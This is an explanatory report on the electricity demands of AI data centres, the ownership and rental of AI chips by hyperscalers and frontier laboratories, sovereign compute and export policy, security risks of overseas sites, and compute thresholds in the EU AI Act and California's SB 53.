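1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

A data centre needs power for more than its AI chips. It must also supply the rest of each server, such as ordinary processors and the links between chips, as well as network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add to the total. Altogether, each 1,000 watts of AI chip power requires about 2,440 watts of site capacity. The older H100 needs proportionally more, at about 2,030 watts per chip, nearly three times its 700-watt rating.

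Cooling accounts for much of the last factor because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The IEA compares the heat from one advanced rack to that of 30 domestic gas boilers. Liquid or air carries the heat to chillers outside, which work hardest on hot afternoons, when other electricity users are also running air conditioning. The 1.4 figure applies at those times, and the yearly average is lower.

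Power demand at an AI data centre can also swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This happens because thousands of chips in a training run calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. On-site batteries can absorb the swings before they reach the grid, and the IEA thinks data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

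### How much of the demand is AI

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. That total includes electricity for video streaming, web hosting and company databases. Use at AI-focused sites grew by 50 per cent. In the spring of 2026 the IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency raised the figure in November to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies.

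The spring projection has AI-focused sites tripling their use by 2030 while conventional ones grow by 40 per cent. Only one split of the totals fits both rates:

| Electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused sites | about 170 | about 510 |
| Other data centres | about 315 | about 440 |
| All data centres | 485 | 950 |

On these figures, AI-focused sites account for 73 per cent of the increase, close to the three quarters that 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026) gives for the November projection. The split is by building, so the AI share excludes AI work in ordinary data centres and includes other work in AI-focused ones.

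A separate estimate is similar. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At 71 per cent of capacity, the average load in Epoch AI's cost model, they would use 187 terawatt-hours a year. Actual use in 2025 should be lower because many of the sites opened during the year.

Forecasts for the 2030s diverge more. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects that all data centres will use 2,354 terawatt-hours by 2035, or 7 per cent of world demand. The IEA also says growth could be faster after 2030, once manufacturers have built more turbines, transformers and memory chips.

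### The United States and China

OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity the year before and the United States had added 51. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026) gives 370 gigawatts for China, on a base of about 3,400. Both figures put China far ahead, but they overstate the difference in usable electricity because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces perhaps a fifth as much electricity over a year as a gigawatt of nuclear power.

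The United States and China also plan differently. Private developers organise and fund 88 per cent of the large power projects under way in the United States. They respond to prices, then wait for a grid operator to study the connection and for regulators to approve any new line. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that these bodies had little practice at handling rapid growth, after two decades in which American demand grew by less than 1 per cent a year. It estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. In China, state-owned companies build lines to a national plan, often before there is demand for them. Since 2022 a government programme called East Data, West Compute has steered data centres towards western provinces with spare power. These sites are better suited to training than to services that must respond instantly to users on the east coast.

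Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there treated electricity as a "solved problem". AI hubs are likely to have good power supplies, so her trip is weak evidence about the rest of the country. Huang's remark that China builds data centres much faster than America also supports her finding, though he gave no Chinese figure to compare with his three years for America.

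China also finds it easier to power its data centres partly because it is short of chips. On the most generous estimate, its factories could make about 5 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If each needed 4,000 watts of site capacity, twice the figure for a real H100, they would require 20 gigawatts, less than 5 per cent of the generating capacity China added in 2024. The United States has to power most of the chips that Nvidia and Google can get made. If China could buy as many, supplying the electricity would be harder than it is now, though probably still easier than in the United States.

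By 2030, natural gas should supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for American data centres, and coal should supply nearly half of the electricity for Chinese AI sites, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

### Does power limit American growth?

CSIS's paper on the electricity bottleneck starts from the premise that power is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Company leaders agree. Huang has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Their companies would benefit from quicker permits, but grid operators, which would not, are also worried. ERCOT forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. In 2025 PJM, the largest American operator, whose territory stretches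 from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, failed to buy as much future generating capacity as it expected to need.

Epoch AI argued in its December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In an earlier study of a hypothetical national AI project on the scale of the Apollo programme, it also concluded that chips would run short before power did. That study is weaker evidence about today's industry, because a national project could override permitting rules that private companies have to obey.

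#### Paying for on-site gas

Much of the optimistic case depends on what AI companies can afford, and a company in a hurry can afford its own gas plant. A data centre with a gigawatt of servers needs about 1.6 gigawatts at peak once networking and cooling are included. The IEA finds that a site relying on its own gas plant must build 30 to 70 per cent extra capacity to allow for breakdowns and swings in load, which brings the total to between 2.1 and 2.7 gigawatts. At the $2,500 per kilowatt that Works in Progress gives for an efficient gas plant, this would cost $5 to $7 billion, compared with $30 billion for the computing equipment.

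Money does not shorten the queue at the turbine factories, though. An AI company can outbid a utility for a place, but that leaves the utility short of turbines. Worldwide orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, and Mother Jones (2025) described the order book of GE Vernova, the leading American maker, as roughly a decade long. Kauf's slides show 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects planned for American data centres, and the IEA's satellite tracking suggests that work has begun on only about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. That will help, but most new sites will still need the grid.

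#### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power avoids the turbine queue. In Texas, panels average about a fifth of their rated output, so supplying a steady gigawatt takes five gigawatts of panels, plus about 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries to last the night. The panels and batteries would cost about $11 billion, assuming a dollar per watt for installed panels and the battery price that Works in Progress cites ($1,300 per kilowatt for four hours of storage). The solar site would cover around 100 square kilometres, and the data centre would still need another power supply for a run of cloudy days.

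#### Flexible demand

The quickest source of new power may be unused capacity in the existing grid. In 2024, 42 per cent of ERCOT's capacity stood unused half of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated that American grids could take nearly 100 gigawatts of new load if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.5 per cent by using less at the busiest times. Works in Progress cites a figure of 76 gigawatts for data centres that agree to disconnect for 22 hours a year. During those hours, they could run on batteries or backup generators, or shut down.

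Shutting down briefly when power is short costs far less than waiting for a guaranteed connection. For the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, 22 idle hours a year would waste $2.3 million of hardware time, while a year's wait would waste about $900 million. Yet few companies have taken this option, partly because nobody offers it. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that markets can already pay power producers to cut output when there is too much, but there is no framework to reward large consumers for cutting demand when there is too little. Regulators increasingly assume that AI sites are inflexible and plan expensive upgrades on that basis. Inference is also harder to interrupt than training, because customers expect a chatbot to work even on the hottest day of the year.

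The Duke figure is a total for whole regions. It does not guarantee room on the line to any one site.

Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity and that the problem is getting it to data centres. PJM's failed purchase shows that some regions are also short of power stations, although many proposed plants are stuck in the same queues. The evidence seems to favour Epoch AI on the industry's total growth and CSIS on the timing of individual projects, since a company can lose two years at one site while its competitors open others. The IEA's projection for 2030 has barely changed in a year and a half despite a huge rise in investment. The agency blames bottlenecks, but these include the memory shortage, so the steady projection doesn't show how much of the delay comes from getting electricity.

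### Who can hold up a connection

Once a company has chosen a site, usually only one utility can connect it to the grid, because most American utilities have a monopoly on the wires in their territory. University of Houston researchers report that utilities increasingly require hyperscalers to bring their own power sources, or firm contracts for power, before connecting them. These requirements favour the richest companies, since a small cloud provider cannot easily finance a power station.

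Grid operators decide the order in which projects connect. Most still use a first-come, first-served queue, but PJM and two other large operators have proposed fast tracks for power projects that score well on readiness or reliability. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in the queue instead, because developers know more about their own prospects than any scoring panel does. An auction would also shift leverage from the people who write the scoring rules to the bidders with the most money, currently AI companies and their suppliers.

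State governments can attach conditions to data centres. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut off their power in an emergency. Minnesota set rules the same year on data centres' electricity and water use. *Boom or bust?*, from the think tank American Experiment, cites a state legislator who said Amazon had been considering several projects in Minnesota and withdrew after the law passed. The think tank opposes the rules, and the legislator's account does not establish why Amazon left. But a company that can build in another state has some leverage, especially before it has bought land.

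Counties and towns control zoning, and some have declared moratoria on new data centres. Opponents have sued, arguing that the moratoria are unconstitutional. Even a moratorium that a court later strikes down can delay a developer by a year, and that delay may matter more than the ruling to a company with chips on order.

Washington has less control over the power supply to data centres than its announcements suggest. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal agencies to offer public land for AI data centres. Ben Della Rocca, who helped write the order, discussed it in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, which called new power capacity the main technological barrier to building data centres over the next five years. President Trump replaced the order that July with one that also speeds up federal permits for projects needing more than 100 megawatts, and the Energy Department chose four of its own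 sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Developers who build on federal land can avoid county zoning boards, but they still have to wait for transformers, and states still approve most new transmission lines.

### Household bills

Political disputes over data centres are increasingly about who pays for the grid. In PJM's territory, electricity suppliers pay power stations each year to promise to be available at peak times, and pass the cost on to customers. The annual total rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. PJM serves some 67 million people, so the increase is about $190 per person, though businesses bear part of it.

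Data centres helped cause the jump by adding demand faster than new plants could connect. Works in Progress also attributes the jump to the connection queue, and calculates that the total would have been 63 per cent lower if PJM had connected 30 per cent of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more. Where a grid has spare capacity, however, a large, steady customer can lower everyone's bills by spreading fixed costs over more units. Kauf's comparison of American states, European countries and parts of Asia from 2019 to 2024 shows no simple link between growth in demand and price. Those years mostly precede the largest AI sites, though, so they are a poor guide to how several gigawatts of new demand arriving at once will affect prices.

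In January 2026 the White House and the governors of several states served by PJM urged the grid operator to hold a special auction in which technology companies would fund new power stations through 15-year contracts. In March, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other large companies signed a pledge at the White House to supply or pay for the power their data centres need, including grid upgrades. The pledge has no penalties, and state commissions set the rates that determine whether households are protected from these costs. If a utility builds a substation for a data centre that closes after five years, for example, other customers may have to keep paying for the substation for decades unless the contract says otherwise.

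### A weaker lever between countries

A utility in Virginia can withhold power from a data centre there, but not from one in Texas or China. Chips are different because a few companies supply everyone, and a government with authority over those companies can block sales to buyers on other continents. Electricity has no supplier as hard to replace as ASML is in chipmaking, because countries can generate it from coal, gas, uranium, sunlight, wind or falling water, and almost every country has at least one of these at home.

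Governments can still disrupt the supply of equipment and fuel. The IEA reports that trade restrictions have already affected batteries and the minerals used in power electronics, where China is a leading supplier. These restrictions raise costs and cause delays, but a buyer who cannot get one kind of battery can usually find another or burn more gas. Fuel gives more leverage over countries that import most of it, as Taiwan does. When war with Iran threatened shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Epoch AI judged that even a prolonged crisis would probably not derail the growth of AI computing, though it could slow construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

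A company refused power in one country may also build in another. Enerdata asks in *The global race for Data Centres* whether restrictions slow the growth of data centres or move it elsewhere. Moving is relatively easy for training, which can run far from users. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. A company that trained this way would need connections from a dozen utilities, but could do without any one of them.

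## Who owns, rents and hosts AI computing capacity

Up to four different parties can have power over the same AI chips: the company that owns them, the company that uses them, the country where they are located, and the government with legal authority over the owner.

| Site | Owner | User | Host country | Owner's home country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX | Anthropic | United States | United States |
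| Amazon's data centres in Bahrain | Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers | Bahrain | United States |
| Nscale's planned European sites | Nscale | Microsoft | Several European countries | United Kingdom |

Bahrain's government can cut the power to Amazon's data centers there, and the US government can order Amazon to stop serving a customer. When people say that a company or country "has" a certain amount of compute, they may mean that it owns, rents or hosts it, and the amounts differ widely. OpenAI, for example, uses more compute than almost anyone but owns very little of it.

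### Five companies own most of the chips

No company publishes a full list of its AI chips, so Epoch AI infers who owns them from sales. It estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share.

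Epoch AI checks those shares against the customers' total investment. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have implied that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment while Meta was expanding its AI work, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 per cent. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and Huawei's to Chinese customers.

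On this basis, Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs. Google probably bought fewer Nvidia chips than Microsoft or Meta, so its lead comes from the chips it designed itself.

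Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. This excludes smuggled chips, but one estimate puts smuggling in 2024 at a little over 100,000 Nvidia chips, about half a per cent of the world total. It also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules began to restrict in November 2026.

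The data do not record where the chips are, so the 71 per cent figure is a better guide to the US government's legal reach over owners than to how much compute is in the United States. It may also overstate the hyperscalers' current share, because Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, equal to 40 per cent of all the compute Google owned nine months earlier.

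### What the frontier laboratories use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading laboratories were using at the end of 2025, whether or not they owned it. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's laboratory.

| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
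| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for the top two overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The estimate for OpenAI is based on its own figures for electrical capacity, while the estimate for Anthropic is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error in the memo's figure because OpenAI may be biased about a rival. The figure also fits poorly with spending. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, though according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it.

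For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its chips. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for companies. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's work takes up 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the rest:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, so DeepMind's share comes to nearly 1.6 million. Both percentages are informed guesses, so the interval is wide.

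The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were running, assuming installation took three months. The laboratories' share of running capacity was therefore about 38 per cent. If installation took six months, only 12 million would have been running, but the estimates for DeepMind and Meta would also be lower, so the share would still be just under half.

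Much of the rest supports older, very profitable businesses. Meta uses roughly half of its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, and Google has similar systems for search and advertising. Smaller developers also rent chips, as do companies that run open-weight models or work on video, biology and robotics. Epoch AI has not tried to measure how much each of these groups uses.

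The laboratories' share is probably rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the world's compute, and theirs kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five. Their growth would soon have to slow after that, because they would already be using most of the world's chips and could expand only as fast as manufacturers produced new ones.

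### What a cloud company can do to its tenants

Anthropic's search for compute in the spring of 2026 illustrates what renting involves. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year but was growing at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. Customers ran into usage limits. In May Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that Musk had built to train his own model, Grok. The lease added about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and Anthropic promptly raised its usage limits.

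Anthropic had begun renting computing capacity from SpaceX, whose head, Elon Musk, also led a rival laboratory. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. The press release did not include the condition, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract did.

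The ordinary terms may matter more, because they let SpaceX end the lease without accusing Anthropic of anything. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that the lease runs for 180 days, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point".

Established cloud companies have less visible kinds of influence. In January 2025 the FTC, one of America's competition regulators, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to equity and a share of revenue, along with some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The laboratories also had to spend large sums on their investors' clouds, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. All three cloud companies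 also develop their own AI models, so they compete with the laboratories they supply. For instance, Google's DeepMind cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic.

#### How laboratories protect themselves

The simplest protection for a company that rents compute is a long contract, which prevents the supplier from suddenly raising the price or giving the chips to someone else. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute this way, but it has to keep paying even if its customers leave. A contract also doesn't guarantee that a data center will be ready on time. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns investors that capacity under contract may not yet have power or permits.

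Laboratories also rent computing capacity from several suppliers. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft, has added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Using several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do, but it helps less when chips are scarce everywhere. By May 2026, rental prices had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and a laboratory that lost a large site would have had trouble finding another of the same size.

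The cloud companies' own chips make Amazon and Google less dependent on Nvidia and give laboratories a cheaper option. But software tuned for Amazon's Trainium chips will not run unchanged on Nvidia's, and Trainium made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. Amazon depended on Anthropic too. By early 2026 Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts was Trainium2, Anthropic was using 58 per cent of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity.

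Amazon and Anthropic also have financial ties. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, and Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion on paper. Amazon would therefore lose heavily by cutting Anthropic off. SpaceX would lose less, because in a shortage it could soon rent Colossus 1 to someone else or use it to train Grok.

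A laboratory can also buy its own chips. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, wrote in November that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers". Musk's laboratory shows the risk of owning chips. It owned most of its compute but lacked the demand to use it all, so the unused chips were worth more to Musk if rented out. One analyst put Grok's revenue at under $1 billion a year in May, when Anthropic's was on track to pass $40 billion.

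### Sovereign compute

Governments worry about dependence too. They usually call AI capacity that foreigners cannot easily take away "sovereign compute", but their programmes differ in which of the four positions they secure. Some governments only put data centres on national soil. Others also want a national company to own the chips, or reserve capacity for local researchers and public services.

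The largest project is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which agreed with the United States in May 2025 to build a 5,000-megawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A GB300, a recent Blackwell model, needs about 3.1 kilowatts of site capacity by Epoch AI's multipliers. If all the imported chips were GB300s, each year's imports would need about 1,550 megawatts and add about 1.3 million H100e, slightly more than Anthropic's total at the end of 2025.

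Deliveries have started more slowly. In November 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia. Even if the UAE received 35,000, they would be 7 per cent of one year's allowance and need only about 110 megawatts. The UAE had also accepted American security conditions, removed Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. It secured a position as a large host by giving Washington more say over how it uses the chips.

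Nscale, a British company, plans to supply Microsoft with 200,000 GB300s, which would need about 620 megawatts. A European company would own the capacity and European countries would host it, but an American company would decide what to run on it.

#### American exports

The Trump administration wants other countries to use American products for AI. Under a July 2025 order, the Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program. In March 2026, the department invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Some groups must be able to supply every layer at any time, while others form to bid for a single project. A foreign government can then buy a complete system from suppliers approved by the US government.

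*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a Chinese view of the programme. The university's analysts think Washington is turning compute into something it can trade for investment and political alignment. Their best evidence is a draft rule the Commerce Department withdrew that month. Under leaked versions, a buyer of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, about 3 megawatts' worth, would have faced light checks. Anyone building with more than 200,000 would have needed security guarantees from the host government and matching investment in American AI. The analysts warn that inspections under such a rule could turn a European data centre into an American "enclave".

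A Chinese university has reason to make American terms sound unattractive, and the US government dropped the rule. But the UAE accepted similar terms even without the rule, and Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official who supported parts of the draft, also feared that Washington meant to use it as leverage over allies.

### The case for building abroad

Egan (2025) makes the main argument for American-led data centres in other countries in *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the Washington think tank CNAS. Power and permits limit how fast America can build at home, while some non-democratic countries have plenty of energy and capital. If Washington refuses to supply them, they will look for other suppliers, and China may eventually have enough chips to sell. If American companies build there instead, the United States can set security rules and draw undecided countries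 closer.

Egan would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, such as Britain and Australia, while other partners would get "subfrontier" compute under safeguards. Egan would also offer those partners useful AI applications, so that fewer countries feel they need frontier-scale compute of their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a similar partnership among democracies, which would fast-track each other's infrastructure investments.

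The changing threshold for "subfrontier" complicates Egan's plan. Filled with GB300s, the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 4 million H100e, more than twice what OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025, making it a frontier site by that standard. But OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, so the campus may fall behind the frontier before it is finished. The plan therefore works only if America keeps building faster than its partners, but Egan proposes going abroad because building at home is difficult.

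### The security objections

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) introduces its study of the risks with the attack. An attacker can stop the chips from running by destroying only a site's transformers or cooling. Owners can reinforce buildings, put them underground or add air defences, but these measures are expensive and may fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones. The host government cannot guarantee safety in a contract because it does not control the attacker.

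Data centres far from the Gulf also have this weakness. Defense.info points out that they are even more concentrated in Virginia, a few miles from the Pentagon. Saboteurs might reach those sites, although Iranian drones cannot easily do so.

The host government may be the threat. It could order a company to hand over data or change how it operates, and in a serious dispute it could seize the site. At $30 billion per gigawatt of servers, the Abu Dhabi campus would contain over $90 billion of equipment. Seized chips would be more useful than a seized EUV machine because they can run for years without help from their manufacturer. But the government would lose access to new chips, and the seized ones would soon be out of date. Quiet pressure seems more likely than seizure. Brookings worries that once America depends on foreign sites that are expensive to move, their hosts could use that dependence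 as leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

Brookings also worries about theft, since spies could copy model weights and some chips are small enough to smuggle. The Cipher Brief reports that critics of the Gulf deals fear China could gain access this way. In a shared building, another tenant may be the threat, so Lawfare advises AI companies renting space in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur to find out who the other tenants are.

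Brookings has not yet estimated how likely any of this is. Its August paper sets out questions for nine months of research, which Google's charitable arm is helping to fund. Brookings wants to work out which kinds of computing can safely go where, and does not oppose foreign sites in general.

A small site can hold a very valuable model, so Egan's division between frontier and subfrontier compute does not fully answer that question. Companies have good reason to run inference near their users, because replies arrive faster. But servers running a frontier model must hold its weights, and two eight-chip servers can be enough for that. An inference site in a risky country therefore needs strong protection against theft, even if nobody could train a frontier model there. A company could also serve an older model from that site and run the newest one from farther away, accepting slower replies.

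Training does not need to happen near users. The main reasons to do it abroad are foreign money and quicker access to power, and Brookings notes that the United States already connects data centres faster than most countries. The case for training in the Gulf is therefore much weaker if American power supply keeps up with demand, as Epoch AI expects, than if power is the tightest limit, as CSIS says.

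## Why policymakers single out compute for monitoring and control

A government that wants to oversee AI development needs something it can see and restrict. An engineer can carry training methods in their head and a model's weights on a hard drive, but the chips for a frontier training run fill a building. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) based the standard case for governing AI through compute on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper's 19 authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, and disagreed about which of its proposals would be wise.

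Supporters of compute controls argue that rules on how people use AI cannot contain the most dangerous systems. No regulator would notice the few chips that run one stolen copy of a model. That copy could do great harm if it designed a new pathogen, because the design could spread without the model. They therefore want governments to oversee development as well, when the developer still needs thousands of chips.

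### Four properties

Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs to AI on four properties:

- Detectability: how easily outsiders can tell that someone has the input or is using it.
- Excludability: how reliably its holder can stop other people from using it.
- Quantifiability: how precisely people can measure it, report it and check the report.
- Supply-chain concentration: how few suppliers control the essential steps in producing it.

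The paper rates compute high on all four properties. It rates algorithms low on two and medium on two, and talent no higher than medium on any. Talent rates lower partly because nobody can reliably measure a researcher's ability, and because civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can track people. The paper does not rate electricity, so the entries for power below apply its definitions to the evidence about grids.

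| Property | Code | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Low: a new method can stay in a private file | High for large clusters, which fill buildings the size of several football fields; low for a few servers | High for large sites: the utility must approve the connection, and satellites can see the cooling equipment. But a meter does not show what the electricity is for |
| Excludability | Low: anyone can copy a published method and use it | High: whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and two people cannot use the same computing time | Medium: a utility can refuse a site, but the owner may build a gas plant or go elsewhere |
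| Quantifiability | Medium: researchers can measure the compute a method saves, but the answer changes with the size of the run | High: inspectors can count chips, and each has a rated speed | High for electricity, but only medium as a guide to compute, because newer chips do more per watt |
| Supply-chain concentration | Medium: a few laboratories lead, but papers and departing staff spread their methods | High: one company makes all EUV machines and another makes most advanced chips | Low: almost every country can generate its own, though a site usually has only one utility |

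Code is the hardest of the three inputs to control. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed, because people who understood it could write it down again. Power is nearly as easy to detect and measure as chips, so governments can use it to find large sites and estimate what they contain, but it gives them much less control than chips do over AI development in other countries.

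The high ratings for chips describe what a government could achieve with good access to records. Current practice falls short. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e. Excludability has also failed at times. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not known of it.

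A government can also regulate AI chips without touching ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

### Seeing who is building what

The first of the paper's three uses for compute is visibility, or knowing who is developing advanced AI. Governments can study public information about data centres, require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs, keep an international register of AI chips, or monitor how the chips are used. Lawmakers have mostly chosen reporting, and use a training-compute threshold to decide who must report.

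A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed the legal compute threshold that triggers extra duties. At six FLOP per weight per token, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator with access to the cloud company's bills can check the developer's figure, because multiplying the chip-hours by the speed the chips achieved should give a similar total.

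The European Union's AI Act and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, set compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. Both thresholds are now in force.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Duties above it | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Publish basic facts about each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
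| Extra duties for large companies | None | Above $500 million in annual revenue: publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large companies only |

Neither law requires a developer to get permission before training. In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it has comparable capabilities. California's law includes no such power, but it counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run.

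SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models that August. By October, New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The 10²⁶ figure covers more developers than it once did. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, nobody had trained a model with that much compute. Ostrovsky now uses it as a round figure for a frontier training run. A developer could reach it in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s, which would cost about $140 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

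#### Small models

A model trained with relatively little compute can still be harmful. DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet V3 became the basis for R1, which alarmed investors. As training methods improve, more models of a given ability will fall below any fixed threshold.

Specialised models can need even less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10²³ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI therefore set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53 applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised biology model can fall outside it at any size.

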